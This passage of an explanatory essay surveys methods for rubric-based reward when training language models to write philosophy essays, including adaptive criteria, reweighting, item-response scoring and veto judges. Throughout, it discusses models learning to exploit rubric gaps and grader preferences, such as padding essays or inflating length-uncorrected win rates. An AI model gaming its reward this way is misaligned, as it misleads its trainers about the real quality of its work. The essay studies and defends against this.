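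The rule that one failure makes the whole answer fail would also have to change, because almost every philosophical position faces some objection that its author hasn't answered. Govier's Good Case is a better target because it covers only the significant objections. The critic should therefore win only if the missing objection would substantially weaken the position.

### Changing the rubric as the model learns

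A fixed rubric has the same weakness as a fixed critic, because the model can learn to exploit its gaps over the course of training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. For each prompt, another language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. Some of these discourage padding, such as one that credits answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". That could help discourage essays that list every objection the author can think of.

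The researchers tested a small model on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The second column of results corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
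| The same, plus criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training with the new criteria produced a gain of 25 points over the untrained model, but correcting for length reduces it to about 2. The criteria also helped slightly on tests with known answers. Accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond was 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for human-written rubrics alone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why the comparisons should involve very good answers. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

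new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1, the original checklist would make replies like A about seven times more likely relative to replies like B. The scores in the last row of the rescored table would instead make replies like B about 17 times more likely relative to replies like A. Mistakes among the highest-scoring answers therefore do the most harm, and a rubric that ranks only the best answers correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one.

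Zhang and colleagues had a model refine each rubric by finding what separated two excellent answers. In one medical case, two answers had tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging. Rubrics refined on several varied pairs raised the trained model's win rate on health questions from 21.7% to 34.4%, and delayed the point at which further training made answers worse. But even the best refined rubrics picked the better of two good answers only 49.2% of the time, counting ties as mistakes. A philosophy rubric can start by separating Reply A from Reply B, but once the model writes like B, the rubric has to score a reply higher if it finds the weaker premise and also deals with freedom.

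Another option is to keep the criteria and change their weights. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of criteria that the model's better answers already meet. If *P* is how fully those answers meet a criterion, from 0 to 1, the method multiplies the weight by roughly (1 − *P*)². If the thesis criterion is at 0.9 and the hidden-premise criterion at 0.3, the factors are 0.01 and 0.49, so from equal starting weights the hidden-premise criterion then counts 49 times as much. Across three models and six tests, the better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points.

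Giving more weight to criteria that stay unmet would quickly end the reward for easy templates. But a criterion can also stay unmet because it is badly written or because the grader can't apply it, and the method would increase its weight too.

Shan and Shao warn that revising a rubric during training can create feedback loops and let criteria drift from their purpose. If both answers in a comparison use templates, for instance, the new criterion may only describe the fuller template. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against drift by testing revised criteria on altered cases as well as the original ones, and by preserving what the first rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. A developer can also monitor training as *Rubric Dropout* does, by having a stronger grader from a different model family mark the same answers every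 20 steps. A growing gap between the two graders' scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the first grader.

### When meeting a criterion is a bad sign

All these methods assume that a reply which meets more of the positive criteria is better. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make the assumption explicit. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats criteria like exam questions. Each has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. The chance that a reply of quality *z* meets a criterion is

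P(meets criterion) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. The method looks at which criteria a reply met and missed, estimates the quality that best explains the pattern, and uses the estimate as the reward. Two replies with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards.

With one small model, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary training, but with two others it made almost no difference. Its clearer advantage is that it requires less checking. The method can choose the most informative criteria, and it nearly matched ordinary training while checking only half of them. But the main results count criteria met, so they don't measure whether the criteria were worth meeting.

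The method requires *a* to be positive, so better replies must always be more likely to meet the criterion. "Raises an objection" may not satisfy this requirement. Suppose 50% of poor replies raise one, along with 95% of mediocre replies written from a template and 80% of excellent replies, because some excellent replies are short and concentrate on the positive case, as Harrell advises. Between the mediocre and the excellent replies, raising an objection is slight evidence of lower quality. Rubric Response Theory would still raise its estimate for every reply that included an objection, and a weighted sum with positive weights has the same flaw.

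Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several kinds of quality could handle rubrics that involve trade-offs. Rewriting the criterion may be easier. Excellent replies probably meet "answers the most serious objection it raises, or changes the thesis" more often than mediocre ones, especially if the criterion doesn't apply to replies too short to need an objection. A developer could check this by having experts rank a sample of essays by quality and seeing whether higher-ranked essays meet each criterion more often.

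### An overall judgement with a veto

Any list of criteria can miss what is wrong with an essay. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. This suggests letting a grader read the whole essay and overrule the checklist. Such a grader could reject Reply A for never discussing the argument it was given.

A strict veto can leave the model with little to learn from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its medical criteria into a single pass-or-fail verdict, and in about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, which gives the training no direction. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a rubric with hard vetoes averaged three to five points below the best weighted sum. In the medical experiment, a single overall score recovered some of the quality lost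 under the weighted sum, but less than half.

Overall judgements can also depend heavily on the judge. In the same research, two language models compared trained and untrained models' answers to science questions without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. A model trained against either judge would learn that judge's preferences. For essays, these may include familiar arguments, as Kim and colleagues found. It would be safer to use the veto only for clear failures and to require agreement between different judges.

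### Judging substance after all

Anyone can check whether an essay contains an objection. But a grader can't tell whether the objection threatens the thesis without understanding what the thesis depends on, or whether the answer to it works without deciding whether that answer is right. Criteria that track the virtue more closely therefore require the grader to judge more of the argument's substance, which rewarding the manner of arguing was supposed to avoid.

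The best reply is that judging one objection is still easier than judging the conclusion. A grader can see that random ballots weaken the argument about the poor without deciding whether voting should be compulsory. Supporters and opponents of compulsory voting could agree on this, because it is mostly about politicians' incentives.

Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence for the reply, since their raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique while disagreeing about its conclusion. But that was one critique out of 52, and the raters had spent hours discussing their scores. The researchers give no comparable figure for disagreement about conclusions, so we can't tell from their results how much easier the objections were to judge. They also found that strength was hard to pin down between about 0.2 and 0.8, where raters occasionally found no concrete reason for a difference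 of less than 0.3. The illustrative strengths for Replies A and B, 0.2 and 0.4, differ by less than that. It would be more honest to use broad bands, such as "no damage", "some damage" and "refuted", than decimals.

In some cases judging the objection is hardly easier. One of the positions they rated holds that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can. According to the critique, if one person was born without legs and the government removed another's just after birth, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Anyone who thinks freedom is about interference will find it weak, so scoring it comes close to taking a side on what freedom is.

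A developer could recruit graders with opposing views and give credit only where they agree. That would keep most disputes about conclusions out of the reward, but it would also change which objections the model learns to raise. In the earlier example about utilitarianism, graders could probably agree on a careful objection about infinite amounts of well-being, but the trolley problem, which appeals to intuition, would divide them. The model would therefore learn to prefer the objection about infinity, even though the trolley problem attacks something more central to the theory.
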